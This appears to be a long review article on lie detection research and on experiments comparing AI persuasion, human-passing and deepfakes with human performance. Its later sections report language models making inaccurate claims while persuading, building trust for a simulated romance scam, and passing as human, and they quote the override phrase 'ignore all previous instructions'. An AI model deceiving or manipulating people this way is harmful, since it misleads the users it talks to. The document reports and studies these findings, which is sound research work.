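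Levine and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2011 by choosing which speakers people saw. Judges did far better than chance when honest speakers looked honest and liars looked dishonest, and worse than chance when the reverse was true. The same person could therefore seem very good or very bad at detecting lies, depending on the speakers.

Speakers also differ in how easily others can detect their lies. In 2010 Levine suggested that a few "transparent" people, who can't lie convincingly, might account for all of the accuracy above chance. If 8% of speakers were completely transparent and judges could only guess about the rest, average accuracy would be

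0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 50% = 54%.

This would also explain why judges differ so little, since almost everyone would catch the same bad liars. The real pattern is probably less extreme, with liars varying by degrees in how easy they are to read.

People therefore differ far more in how often others believe them than in how well they catch lies. In the example, judges catch 47% of the average speaker's lies but only 33% of the honest-looking speaker's. Replacing an ordinary judge with a one-in-a-thousand judge would raise overall accuracy by only about 3 points, which would do little to close that gap. A gang of fraudsters can exploit this by having its most honest-looking member talk to victims. The victims can't protect themselves in the same way, because they would struggle to find anyone much better than themselves at judging a stranger's manner.

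## What improves lie detection

Giving a judge better information can improve lie detection much more than choosing a better judge, which helps little because people vary so slightly in how well they can spot a lie from a stranger's manner. According to Social Science Space, Levine distinguishes passive lie detection, in which the judge only observes the speaker, from active lie detection, in which the judge also gathers evidence and questions the speaker.

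### Teaching people what to look for

Most training teaches judges which cues to watch for as they observe a speaker. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained ones. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations for lies but only 0.06 for truths.

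*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) reports earlier figures in which accuracy on lies rose from 49% to 55% with training, while accuracy on truths fell from 58% to 56%. Levine puts the typical overall improvement at 4 or 5 percentage points, or about one more correct answer on a test of 20 statements.

Some of the benefit of lie-detection training may come from taking any course at all. In 2005 Levine and colleagues compared real training with a placebo course, which taught people to watch for useless cues. In the first experiment, the people who learned the supposedly valid cues did worst. The test clips showed only two speakers, and three of the four cues happened to point the wrong way in them. Training helped only when the researchers based it on cues they had already found in the test clips. Accuracy was then 58%, compared with 56% for the placebo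 and 50% for no training. Nobody could design such a course for real cases, because it requires knowing in advance which statements are lies.

Hauch and colleagues found that training people to judge what speakers say worked better than training them to watch nonverbal behaviour. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, an experiment with 90 people, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues found that a course on recognising very brief facial expressions did not improve lie detection.

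### Questions that draw on evidence

An interviewer who already knows something about the events can compare the speaker's story with it. Police often begin by presenting their evidence, which tells a guilty suspect what the story has to explain. Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, taught police trainees to hold it back:

1. Before the interview, find the facts in the case file that a guilty suspect would want to hide, such as a sighting of their car near the crime.
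2. Ask the suspect for a free account of the day, without mentioning those facts.
3. Ask specific questions about them without revealing them, such as whether the suspect has a car, whether they used it that day and where they drove.
4. Reveal the evidence at the end, and judge whether the suspect's story fits it.

Liars tend to avoid or deny incriminating facts that they think nobody else knows, while innocent people usually mention them because they believe they have nothing to hide.

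In the experiment, 82 trainees each interviewed one mock suspect. The guilty suspects had stolen money from a briefcase in a shop, while the innocent ones had only touched the briefcase, so the fingerprints and witness statements fitted both groups. Half the trainees had taken a course of about three hours, and they judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly (85.4%). The rest judged 23 of 41 correctly (56.1%). With so few interviews, the trained group's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 93%, but even the low end is far above the usual 54%. The trained interviewers were equally accurate with liars and truth-tellers, so the course had not simply made them more suspicious.

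Being able to ask questions was not enough, since the trainees in the untrained group could also ask whatever they liked. In another experiment by the same group of researchers, 30 criminal investigators with an average of almost 22 years in the police questioned mock suspects in their own way. They were right 56.7% of the time, the same rate as when they watched a colleague's interview.

The strategic use of evidence works only if the interviewer has evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. A liar who guesses what the police have found can tell a story that fits. The technique also takes practice, which language models may make easier to get. *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects to Train Strategic Use* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that practising on suspects played by a language model helps people interview human mock suspects.

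Questions can also help when there is no case file. Levine describes a 2014 trial at international airports by Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando, who trained some security agents to spot suspicious behaviour and others to question passengers and assess their answers. The first group caught 3% of the people posing as passengers, while the second caught about two-thirds. Those figures leave out false alarms, which matter a great deal at an airport because almost everyone there is honest.

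### Making lies harder to tell

Another interview method relies on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Interviewers increase that effort (for example, by asking for the story in reverse order), encourage people to say more, or ask unexpected questions. *An evaluation of cognitive lie detection training* explains that liars prepare answers to the questions they expect, so an unexpected question forces them to invent an answer on the spot.

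*A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Aldert Vrij, Ronald Fisher and Hartmut Blank, put the approach's overall accuracy at 71%. The approach correctly classified 67% of truths, compared with 57% for standard interviews. But in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (2018), Levine, Blair and Carpenter objected that the analysis mixed people's judgments with classifications made by a statistical formula. They also found that accuracy in the comparison groups was unusually low and that the least reliable data gave the most favourable results. In their reanalysis, the cognitive approach's advantage was much smaller.

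Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, looked only at human judges and found an average accuracy of 60%, which fell to 55% (interval 49% to 61%) after correcting for publication bias. Judges told which cues to look for scored 76%, compared with 52% for the rest. The interviews may therefore create useful differences between liars and truth-tellers that people miss unless someone points them out. But if researchers chose the cues because those cues had worked in the same or similar interviews, 76% would be too optimistic for new cases.

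### Expert questioners

The highest accuracy comes from experiments in which skilled interrogators tried to get the truth out of people. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), students had a chance to cheat in a quiz for cash prizes. An expert then interviewed 33 of them and correctly judged whether each had cheated. In a second experiment, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews and were right in 97.8% of them. Students who watched recordings of the interviews were right 79.1% of the time in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second.

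Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes the conditions behind these figures. Only four of the first 33 students had cheated, so calling everyone honest would have scored 88%. More importantly, all four confessed. In the second experiment there was cheating in 40 of the 89 cases, and the agents obtained confessions in 34 of them. A judge who relied only on the confessions would have been right in those 34 cases and in the 49 without cheating, which is

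(34 + 49)/89 ≈ 93%.

The agents were right in 87 cases, but confessions had already settled all but four of them. The experts' main skill was getting people to confess, which also explains why students did so well with the recordings.

The first interrogator did this in about four minutes. He asked the students how they had known the answers and what their quiz partner was likely to say when interviewed next. He also threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but suggested that cheating for money would not be so bad. Similar tactics led many innocent students to confess in Russano's experiment. Nobody falsely confessed in Levine's experiments, but only 78 interviews involved no cheating, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

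### Judging by detail alone

People can also detect lies better without asking questions if they ignore almost every cue. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) told people to consider only how detailed a statement was, including its descriptions of people, places, actions and times. In one version of the rule, the judge rates detail from 0 to 10 and believes any statement that scores 6 or more.

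Across nine studies, accuracy with such rules ranged from 59% to 79%. The best result came from four interviewers who applied the rule on the spot to 44 people and correctly classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies. In two other studies, people who judged only detail were about 5 and 7 percentage points more accurate than those who also considered three other cues. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated this comparison with 549 people and found a smaller advantage, 67% versus 64.2%. The advantage disappeared when people had no explicit cut-off.

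A speaker's manner can still distract people who are trying to follow the rule. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, showed students videos in which liars and truth-tellers looked away equally often. Students who used the rule scored 83.5%, and those who judged freely scored 57.1%. In another set of videos, the honest speakers looked away and the liars looked at the interviewer. Students scored 59.5% with the rule and 56.8% without it. Each set contained only eight speakers, so the drop in the rule's accuracy may partly reflect other differences between the speakers.

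The rule suits accounts of recent events, where an honest person remembers details and is willing to give them. Verschuere and colleagues warn that liars with more at stake might add details. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested whether a language model could help liars do this, using 243 true stories about people's lives and 262 invented ones. Readers who used the rule rated a true story higher than an invented one 58% of the time, compared with 51% for readers who judged honesty directly. When GPT-4o rewrote the invented stories for readers who look for detail, the 58% fell to 50%, the same as guessing. A liar who knows the rule and has a chatbot can therefore defeat it easily, at least in writing.

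### Asking other people

Pooling opinions helps when people make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 54% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right

0.54³ + 3 × 0.54² × 0.46 ≈ 56%

of the time. With 101 such judges it would be about 79%. But judges' errors are not independent, because an honest-looking liar fools most of them at once.

Discussing a statement may improve lie detection more than voting on it. In 2015 Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley reported four experiments in which groups of three who talked before deciding were more accurate than individuals, mainly because they caught more lies. Combining individual opinions without discussion did not produce the same benefit, so people seem to have learned something from one another's observations. The groups still misjudged many statements. A friend may help more by knowing a relevant fact than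 by giving a second opinion on how someone behaves.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. The examiner usually compares reactions to questions about the offence with reactions to other questions. The polygraph measures reactions more precisely than an observer can, but both can mistake an honest person for a liar, because an honest person who fears being disbelieved can react as strongly as someone who is lying.

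The polygraph detects lies better than people do by watching. In 2003 the National Academies reviewed 57 polygraph studies, most of them of low quality. In the typical laboratory study, a randomly chosen liar had about an 86% chance of scoring as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller. The people tested generally had no training in how to beat the test.

The review also showed why this is not good enough for screening employees, among whom spies are very rare. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test is slightly more accurate than most studies suggested. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail, or 200 for every spy caught. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass. Some people confess because they believe the machine works, so a polygraph can be useful to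 investigators whatever its accuracy.

### Language models as lie detectors

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a small language model on 4,542 other stories from the same collection, each labelled as true or invented. It classified 78% of the 505 test stories correctly, compared with 64% for a simpler program that only counted words and short phrases. On the measure they used for readers, the model ranked a true story above an invented one 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people who used the detail rule and 51% for people without it.

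The comparison gave the software an advantage, because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of this kind of story and the readers had seen none. The result shows that the texts contain clues that people miss, but not that the same model would work on police statements or business emails. Past attempts to combine cues give reason to doubt that it would.

Liars can adapt to software too. When GPT-4o rewrote the invented stories to fool the word-counting program, the program's accuracy fell to 51%. Rewriting them to seem truthful to people lowered the trained model's accuracy only to between 71% and 77%. The researchers did not try an attack designed for that model, so how well it would resist one is unknown.

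General-purpose models without special training seem to be much less accurate. In 2025 David Markowitz and Timothy Levine reported 12 experiments in which such models judged human speakers. In one, on interrogations, the models caught about 86% of the lies but recognised only about 20% of the truths, so they would have been right about 53% of the time on an even mix of the two. But they leaned towards belief when judging what people said about their friends. Their scepticism depended on the setting, much as a person's does, and did little to help them tell lies from truths.

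### What a listener can use

The most accurate methods give the listener facts to check, earlier evidence to compare with the speaker's story, or a way to get the speaker to reveal more. An employer interviewing an employee may have all three. A listener has fewer of these when the speaker is anonymous or knows far more about the subject than the listener does.

| What helps | If the other party is anonymous | If the other party knows far more |
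|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | The listener can check public facts, but not claims about the speaker's own life | The listener can check single facts, but may not notice what the speaker has left out |
| Earlier evidence | The listener doesn't know the speaker's record or motives | The listener may know the speaker's record, but has little knowledge of the subject to compare with the claims |
| Questions | The speaker can leave, and has little reason to confess | The speaker can answer easily, and the listener can't tell a good answer from a bad one |

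When a speaker is anonymous and better informed than the listener, the conversation itself offers very little evidence of whether the speaker is lying. The listener can still delay the decision and ask an independent person who knows the subject as well as the speaker does, if there is time and such a person is available.

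## How AI systems compare with human persuaders in experiments

The listener may not know who is behind an AI chatbot, and the chatbot can produce facts on almost any subject faster than anyone can check them. Even so, early experiments found AI about as persuasive as people, and only more recent ones found it clearly better.

### From parity to advantage

In 2023 Huang and Wang combined the results of 121 experiments covering 53,977 people in total. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports their finding that AI changed attitudes and behaviour as well as human communicators did, but was worse at changing people's intentions.

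*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But the results varied much more than chance would explain, and AI did better in the later studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five used the early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the average is weak evidence of how well a newer model persuades in conversation.

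Some of those seven studies found an advantage for AI, including two that used live conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute written debates with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received basic facts about the person, such as their age, education and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of leaving the person more in agreement with its side. Odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of 1.81/2.81, so GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without the facts, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

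The human opponents in that study had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues therefore paid people to persuade. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Human persuaders raised this to 78% when they argued for the right answer and lowered it to 62% when they argued for the wrong one. With Claude, the figures were 82% and 55%.

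Claude's advantage shrank as quiz takers gained practice. It was about 13 percentage points on the first question and fell by about one point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards, but they did not lose trust in human persuaders in the same way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat the human persuaders overall, so the result also depends on the model.

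### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Its results show what makes one AI system more persuasive than another, but not how AI compares with humans, because the study used no human persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table shows how many points this and other changes added on a 100-point scale of agreement. Most of the starting figures come from the version of the paper they prepared for the journal *Science*.

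| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A reward model, with open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

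Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing power added only 1.6 points. At that rate, raising the effect from 10.6 to 20 points through size alone would take nearly a million times as much computing power. Training made a larger difference. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although they were probably about the same size. The reward model also made a small open-source model roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a persuader does not necessarily need one of the largest models.

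Information about the listener helped much less in the 2025 experiments than Salvi and colleagues' debates might suggest. The experiments were far larger than the debates and tried several ways of using such information, none of which added more than one point. This fits the earlier evidence that tailoring adds little. But the benefit of conversation conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' finding that six-turn conversations with GPT-4 did not clearly beat a generic message.

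Telling models to use facts made them more persuasive than seven other instructions did, including one that simply told them to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to imitate deep canvassing or appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models given that simple instruction.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to rate 466,769 claims and checked it against professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasiveness, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A model may start inventing evidence once it has used up the good evidence for a position.

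The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and information about the listener had an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Chatbots and election candidates

Chatbots changed opinions about candidates less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had people talk with chatbots that supported one side in a national election. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports the results for more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada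 and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. Effects also exceeded 10 points in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. That fits the evidence that campaigns change more minds when the ballot carries no party label. But Canadian and Polish candidates have party labels too, so American voters may also have been harder to persuade because they already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris.

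Waldron describes the 3.9 points as about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier American elections. Those tests involved different people and candidates, so the comparison is rough. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which may have made them more resistant than unsuspecting voters. They had also agreed to take part, whereas voters outside a study can ignore a chatbot.

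In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos. Four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The experiment shows that a long chat persuaded people more than a short video did, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than people.

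Their second experiment, in November 2025, compared Grok 4, which was also in the first, with three newer models. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people on its side by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's average effect across both issues from 20.4 points to 11.0.

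### AI against debaters and canvassers

The studies so far compared AI with ordinary people, with other AI systems or with short videos. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a harder test in their 2026 contest, whose human persuaders were described earlier. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to use facts and evidence.

In the first two experiments, AI moved listeners by an average of 13.9 points more than a neutral chat did. It beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached and by 4.1 points afterwards (interval 2.5 to 5.7). In a third experiment, it beat the professional canvassers by 5.9 points. No individual person's estimated effect reached the AI's average of 13.9 points.

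AI did better than human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue, and among those who already leaned towards the stance and so had less room to move. Of the listeners who began opposed, 48% supported the stance after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some of these listeners probably started near the middle of the scale, where a small change is enough to switch sides.

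Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. To test this, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions until its messages were about as long as a debater's. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left an estimated difference of 0.0 between it and the coached debaters, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

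The tie may slightly overstate the AI's persuasiveness, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it still wrote roughly a quarter more words in total. But the debaters had chosen the ten topics and prepared for many hours. A model that can equal them without preparation could probably do the same on thousands of other topics, which no debater could.

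### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better because it makes more factual claims. Claim density, their term for the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, was about 37 for the unrestricted AI and about 12 for the slowed-down AI.

Researchers compared average claim density with average persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, such as those with elite debaters or with a particular AI model. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in effects. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero. When they slowed the AI down, listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about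 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was.

This is strong evidence of an association, but it doesn't show that the claims themselves change people's minds. In the experiment that slowed the AI down, listeners got fewer claims, but they also got fewer words and more time to think of objections. Any of these changes could have reduced the effect.

The debaters' own figures also fit the explanation imperfectly. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the AI gained 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 3 claims before coaching and 4.6 after it. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many. If each doubling were worth 2.6 points, it should have beaten the coached debaters by about

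2.6 × log₂(12/4.6) ≈ 3.6 points,

but it only tied with them. Either the debaters' claims were individually more persuasive, or something other than the number of claims also matters.

Chen and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt. Among the conversations they analysed, those with more sources and numbers did not change people's views more. Views changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged the person to act, for example by signing a petition. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems to agree, so this is weak evidence that the suggestion itself persuades.

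Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, using words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues checked their own data and found that AI used fewer such words than people did.

Even if claims do persuade, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Listeners might also take many arguments as a sign of a strong case without considering each one. To separate these possibilities, researchers could keep the length and speed of messages the same and randomly vary how many claims they contain. They would also need to vary how relevant the claims are to each listener.

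### Donations

People may change a survey rating without acting on it, so Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment is an important check. Participants could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a gift would achieve, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Human canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

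Larger gifts accounted for most of the extra money. The average gift among donors was about 13 pence higher with AI than with canvassers, and the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher.

The experiment shows that AI can influence what people do with real money, but the money was a small bonus they had only just received. About four and a half months later, researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus and could not detect any remaining effect of either kind of persuader.

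### How long the effects last

The researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, and 2,782 answered. By then, the human persuaders' effect on attitudes had almost disappeared. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), so AI was still slightly ahead.

Other studies suggest that much of this loss happens early. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, similar to the one-third that remained in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. In the 2026 contest, about 15% of AI's effect remained at follow-up, which was typically ten months later.

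An effect of 1.9 points is small but notable for one conversation of about 15 minutes. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect would be about 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the average effect of deep canvassing on attitudes to immigrants. By then, the advantage over human persuaders had fallen to 1.5 points, from more than 5 immediately after the conversation.

### Longer relationships

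A single conversation gives a persuader little chance to win someone's trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting scams, which depend on trust. The fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment.

In one experiment, researchers told 22 people that they would chat with two others over seven days. One was a human operator and the other was a language model that imitated the way people text. Participants trusted the model more on average. About 10 of them (46%) did what the model asked, and about 4 (18%) did what a human operator asked. With so few participants, the true rates could be very different from these, although chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in trust.

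This result suggests that AI's advantage does not always depend on fast messages full of facts, since a friendly chat contains few facts and the model was imitating human texting habits. But the experiment covered only the trust-building stage, and getting someone to hand over their savings is much harder. The study also doesn't show how the model would compare with an exceptionally skilled con artist.

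Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff followed scripts to find targets and build their trust. A language model could do much of this work. By Herley's arithmetic, the cheaper conversations could let fraud spread even if the model were no more persuasive than the people it replaced.

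Repeated contact does not always favour AI. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became less willing to follow the AI within ten questions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a much longer attempt had little effect. More evidence may come from *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of conversations in which people discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks.

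### How far this supports the superhuman claim

These results establish the first version of the superhuman claim, that AI persuades better than typical experts, for text conversations between strangers. They come from large randomised experiments on political opinions and small donations.

These results also largely support the second version, that AI persuades better than the best human. But the spread in human skill is uncertain enough that a rare debater might still beat 13.9 points, and the contest did not include experienced salespeople, politicians or anyone the listener already trusted. When AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the best human group, it only tied with them, so its advantage may be much smaller where people speak rather than type.

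These results fall far short of the third version, that AI can control almost anyone. About half of the people who initially opposed a policy still did not support it after talking with AI, and most of the average effect disappeared within months.

The models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Newer models may persuade better, especially if developers train them to, so 13.9 points is not an upper limit for AI. The 2025 and 2026 experiments differed in their topics and comparison groups, so we can't use them to measure how quickly AI persuasion is improving.

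## Whether people notice deception by AI systems

AI can deceive people by posing as a human, by fabricating pictures and recordings, or by making false claims in conversation. Researchers usually test these separately, and someone who notices one may easily miss another.

### Telling an AI from a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 284 students and online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. An interrogator who couldn't tell them apart would pick the machine as the human half the time.

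Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% when the researchers told the models to play an introverted young person who used slang. With only a basic instruction to seem human, the models were picked in 36% and 38% of games, respectively. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23%. In longer games of 15 minutes, they picked GPT-5 in 59% and LLaMa in 56%.

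Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, far more often than if they had guessed at random. Its messages therefore differed from those of real people, but in ways that interrogators took as signs of a human. People make a similar mistake when they believe liars who look honest.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, but questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted who would do well.

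Two smaller studies got different results on how easily a machine can pass as human. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. The extra time may have helped participants, but the study used the older GPT-4, and tripling the time did not help Jones and Bergen's interrogators. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the model to have trouble with the language and culture. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

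AI seems easier to identify in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45% on the same task.

Players in a Turing test also know that one of their partners is a machine, whereas people in ordinary life may not consider that they could be talking to one. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, describes an experiment in which people were right 85% of the time when researchers had warned them that their chat partner might be an AI, and 52% of the time when they hadn't. This fits Levine's theory that people rarely look for deception until something prompts them. But a warning can't help much if the machine seems more human than the real person does.

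An AI may have to be less persuasive to pass as a person. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, listeners rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. The researchers didn't ask listeners whether their partner was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how many guessed that it was.

### Telling fabricated media from real media

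Deepfakes are AI-generated pictures, recordings or texts that people could mistake for real ones. *As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, combined 56 papers covering 86,155 people. The table shows how often people classified material correctly.

| Medium | Accuracy | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
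| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Diel and colleagues call this chance-level performance because every interval includes 50%. But the intervals are wide enough to also fit a modest ability, and they overlap too much to show which medium people judge best. A newer meta-analysis suggests that people do have a slight ability, at least with faces. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of 13,197 people and found an accuracy of 56.1%, which was above chance. People did better with real faces than with fake ones. Bond and DePaulo found a similarly slight ability to detect lies, and a similar lean towards believing.

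Average detection rates hide large differences between methods of making fakes. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people watched equal numbers of real and AI-generated clips. They recognised 79% of the fakes made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those made from a written description. They correctly classified 64% of the real clips. The paper reports a bias towards assuming that clips were artificial, but these figures imply that viewers called slightly fewer than half of all clips AI-generated.

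Viewers can also do much better than the averages suggest. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), they correctly classified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes. They were equally confident about both, even though they made more mistakes with the deepfakes.

Runway, an AI video software company, tested its own Gen-4.5 model on 1,043 people and reported a lower accuracy of 57.1%. Of these people, 99 scored at least 15 out of 20, but luck alone would produce about 83 such scores if everyone had a true accuracy of 57.1%, so the test provides little evidence of unusually gifted viewers. A talent for spotting one kind of fake also may not extend to others. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people recognised both fake faces and fake voices more often than chance, but that this was not one general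 skill.

Cloned voices are especially useful to fraudsters because people trust a voice they know. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real voice for the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Feedback, training and software can help. Accuracy with such aids was about 65% in Diel and colleagues' analysis and 62.2% in Stockner and colleagues'. Software alone can do far better on some material. In a test of 200 faces described in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 2,200 people did no better than chance, while two algorithms were right about 97% and 79% of the time. This result did not extend to videos.

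### Telling an AI's false claims from its true ones

People can also know they are talking to an AI and still believe false things it tells them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false.

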